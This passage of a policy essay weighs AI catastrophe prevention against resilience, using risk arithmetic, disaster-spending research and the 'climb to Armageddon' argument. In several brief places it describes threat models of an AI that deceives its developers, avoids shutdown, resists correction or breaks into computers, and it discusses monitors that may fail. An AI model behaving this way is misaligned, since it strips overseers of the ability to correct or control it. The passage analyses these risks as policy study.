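Halving the failure rate of prevention still halves the total, to 1.85%. But halving the 20% failure rate of response lowers the total only to 3.35%, because a better response doesn't help against the common cause. Even if response worked perfectly in every other case, the total would still be 3%.

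| Share of cases in which one cause defeats both later layers | Total risk | Risk after halving prevention failures | Risk after halving the independent response failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 1.45% | 0.73% | 0.98% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 1.85% | 3.35% |
| 80% | 8.2% | 4.1% | 8.1% |

Correlation explains only part of the increase from 1% to 3.7%. With the common cause, response fails in 44% of cases overall and resilience in 65%. If they failed that often independently, the total would be about 2.9%. But halving either rate would still halve the risk if the failures were independent, so correlation matters most for deciding where to spend money.

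Much of the disagreement about AI concerns this share. People who expect AI to remain a tool can argue that an error in a hospital's scheduling software doesn't affect the food in a warehouse, so the share should be small and resilience is a good investment. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a system more capable than people at almost everything, which could use the same abilities to deceive its developers, avoid a shutdown and prevent people from rebuilding. If they are right, the share is close to 100% and nearly all the money should go to prevention. Both sides may be reasoning correctly from different assumptions, and no past catastrophe can show which assumption is right.

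A government that can't settle this can still try to reduce the share itself. In the example, lowering it from 30% to 15% cuts the total from 3.7% to 2.35%, a much larger reduction than halving the independent failures of response would bring. The government could do this by building layers that don't rely on the same networks, suppliers or people, such as valves that staff can close by hand.

The table compares equal improvements, which may have very different costs. If halving prevention failures costs $10 billion and halving response failures costs $100 million, then with a 30% share, spending a billion dollars at those rates reduces risk by about 0.19 percentage points through prevention or 3.5 through response. Response would then be the better place to start, despite the correlation. The comparison changes as spending grows, because the cheapest improvements usually come first. The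 calculation also leaves out the benefit of using prevention and response to stop smaller disasters, which are much more common than those that threaten everyone.

### Reasons to pay early

The strongest reason to prepare early is that institutions take years to build. The UN nuclear agency that helped governments respond quickly to Chernobyl was already 29 years old when the reactor exploded.

Early spending is also less likely to be wasted if it helps in many different futures. *No Place to Hide* reviews which places would best withstand dangers such as nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and large cyberattacks. Producing enough food, governing well and avoiding single points of failure help against several of them. However, some strengths conflict. Isolation can protect an island from the first effects of a disaster, but even Australia, which did well against the widest range of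 dangers, would need trade and cooperation. *Extinction of the human species* adds that a civilisation that deals well with the threats it knows will have more resources and better institutions for dealing with unknown ones.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, RAND, 2026) gives a commercial reason to prepare. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, so a country's success will depend on what it has left after paying for the damage. In his invented example, one country earns $100 billion a year from AI but loses $40 billion of it to accidents. Another starts two years later and earns $90 billion a year, but loses only $10 billion. The second country starts $120 billion behind, but gains $20 billion on the first each year and catches up after six years. This argument may appeal to leaders who don't believe in a catastrophe, but it assumes that both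 countries survive their accidents.

Another argument is that governments prepare too little because voters don't reward them for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with data from US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared the vote for the president's party with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness in the three years before each election. They followed each county over time and allowed for national swings, so that lasting differences between counties, such as party loyalty or frequent flooding, wouldn't be mistaken for effects of spending.

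When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. On average, the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Yet preparedness seems to have been an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising preparedness spending by 1%, or $6.7 million over two election cycles, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49 million. Each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in that cycle. They put the value of each dollar at about $15 when they included the benefits in later cycles, allowing for interest and the gradual wear of things like flood barriers.

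The $15 is an average, and Healy and Malhotra note that the next project might be worth less if governments choose the most urgent ones first. The estimate is also imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the saving in one cycle. Applying the figure to AI would be a mistake, because engineers have long experience with floods but none with an AI that resists correction.

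The result about voters is more likely to carry over to AI, because people know who sent them a relief payment but can't see a catastrophe that a safety rule prevented. However, voters in the study rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but not relief for shared needs such as clearing debris, so they may simply like receiving money. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research published in 2022, reports that voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators assume. Politicians might therefore win votes by preparing if they made that work more visible.

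### Reasons to hold back

People may prepare for the wrong threat. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government shifted its attention to terrorism. Healy and Malhotra found that spending on preparedness for natural disasters, excluding grants for firefighters, fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans. The cuts may not have made that flood worse, but they show how easily the response to one disaster can take money from preparation for the next. After the summer of 2026, governments could likewise concentrate on agents that break into computers and neglect the gradual surrender of decisions to AI. The best way to avoid this mistake is to favor measures that work against several dangers.

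Preparation can also create false confidence. Suppose a new monitor halves each AI agent's chance of causing an accident, and a company responds by running three times as many agents. The expected number of accidents rises by half. The company can avoid this by measuring how often the monitor fails in staged attacks and expanding only as fast as the results justify. But a company in a close race with competitors has a strong incentive to interpret the results too favorably.

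Powers created for an emergency may outlast it. The US Congress expanded government surveillance in October 2001 and set many of the new powers to expire at the end of 2005. It then renewed most of them, and the power to collect business records did not lapse until 2020. An expiry date is still useful because legislators have to vote again to keep the powers, but they may choose to renew them.

Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, takes this danger seriously without dismissing the risks from AI. She uses Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, a world of constant experiment and competition, and stasis, which values stability and control. Bostrom's idea of worldwide surveillance and plans to leave advanced AI to a single project both lean heavily towards stasis. Toner objects that people who look for ways to control civilisation-destroying inventions often ignore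 how bad those controls would be if no such invention existed.

Toner accepts, though, that an AI takeover would end dynamism as well. She prefers measures that leave more room for experiment, such as making companies more transparent, protecting whistleblowers, supporting outside auditors, and developing technologies that defend against other technologies. She admits that she doesn't have a full solution.

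The objection about cost is stronger for some programmes than for others. Suppose a $20 billion programme might prevent a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. It pays for itself on average if it lowers the catastrophe's probability by at least 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small for an event that has never happened, so Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to distrust the calculation. The objection is much weaker for a programme that would recover most of its cost through ordinary benefits, such as shorter power cuts.

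### Could safety measures make the disaster worse?

In the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a stranger objection. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. Without it she will soon fall and break a few bones, but with it she will climb much higher and the fall will kill her. Giving her the chalk would be irresponsible.

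Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen at some point. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

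It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle, and ask anyone who finds the conclusion absurd to say which premise is wrong. They don't apply the argument to safety in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't gradually make them more dangerous.

An optimist could reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people or devices, and that the last steps towards perfection are the hardest, whereas causing damage doesn't require such precision. A brief lapse could be enough to cause a catastrophe even if safety is usually ahead of the danger.

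Others would limit the damage from a catastrophe instead of preventing it. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral drug, unless the measures encourage companies to build more powerful AI faster. But they doubt that such measures would be good enough against a final catastrophe.

People could learn from the first failure, so it might also help to consider what happens after it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same argument then applies to the next climb, and the one after that. They concede that they have no decisive reply to someone who thinks only a severe first failure would persuade people to stop climbing for good.

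The argument is stronger than it first appears, because even a safeguard that would probably prevent a failure can raise the expected damage. Suppose that without a certain safeguard, an AI system would fail early and do $10 billion of damage. With the safeguard, it would either never fail or fail later and do $1 trillion of damage. The safeguard lowers the expected damage only if it is more than 99% likely to prevent the failure altogether.

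However, the argument applies only to safeguards that let AI development continue to a more dangerous level. OpenAI's repairs in the autumn of 2026 may be an example, since they allowed it to resume training its most capable models. A limit on computing power does the opposite by keeping development at a less dangerous level. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view.

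Refusing safeguards would also help only if a mild failure stopped or slowed AI development. The incidents of 2026 led to short pauses and voluntary promises, after which development continued. Those incidents were far milder than the failures Cappelen and colleagues have in mind, but they suggest that people could suffer early failures and still go on to build AI powerful enough to cause a fatal one.

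### Investments that survive most of the objections

An investment is easier to defend if it would be useful even if no catastrophe occurred, if people can reverse it, and if it doesn't speed up the development of more dangerous AI. The table compares some of the main candidates.

| Investment | Value if no catastrophe comes | Main objection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Offline backups and manual work in essential services | High, because they help after storms, cyberattacks and faulty updates | A hostile AI that survives could attack the services again |
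| Independent measurement of AI abilities and incidents | High, because it would also show if the fears were exaggerated | Companies may withhold the most useful evidence |
| Trained responders who rehearse with the people in charge | Fairly high, because they can help in other emergencies | The rehearsal may not resemble the real event |
| Tools for checking limits on computing power | Low unless governments agree on limits | Governments could misuse them, and better algorithms may make them obsolete |
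| Safeguards for more capable AI agents | High for the companies and their customers | They may carry AI to a level at which failures are worse |
| Surveillance of whole populations | Doubtful | It would be intrusive and hard to abolish |

Backups and manual skills in hospitals, power stations and waterworks are the strongest candidates for early funding. They meet Wildavsky's demand for resources that work against surprises, and a hospital can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Gruetzemacher points out that resilience doesn't depend on governments agreeing to slow AI, which is politically contentious, or on researchers solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Resilience also seems unlikely to encourage reckless development, because few AI companies consider how well essential services could cope with a failure when deciding what to build.

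Independent measurement is almost as easy to defend, because it shortens the period in which governments have to choose without evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor want it in order to avoid needless restrictions, and people who fear an intelligence explosion want it as a warning. It costs little compared with AI development, as long as evaluators can see the relevant data and publish what they find.

The hardest preparations to judge are the tools for checking limits on computing power. They would be of little use if AI stays controllable, but if the pessimists are right about the common cause, backups won't be enough and governments will need the limits. Developing and testing the tools now, and deciding later whether to use them, would cost far less than enforcing a limit that may prove unnecessary, and would save several years if governments do need one.
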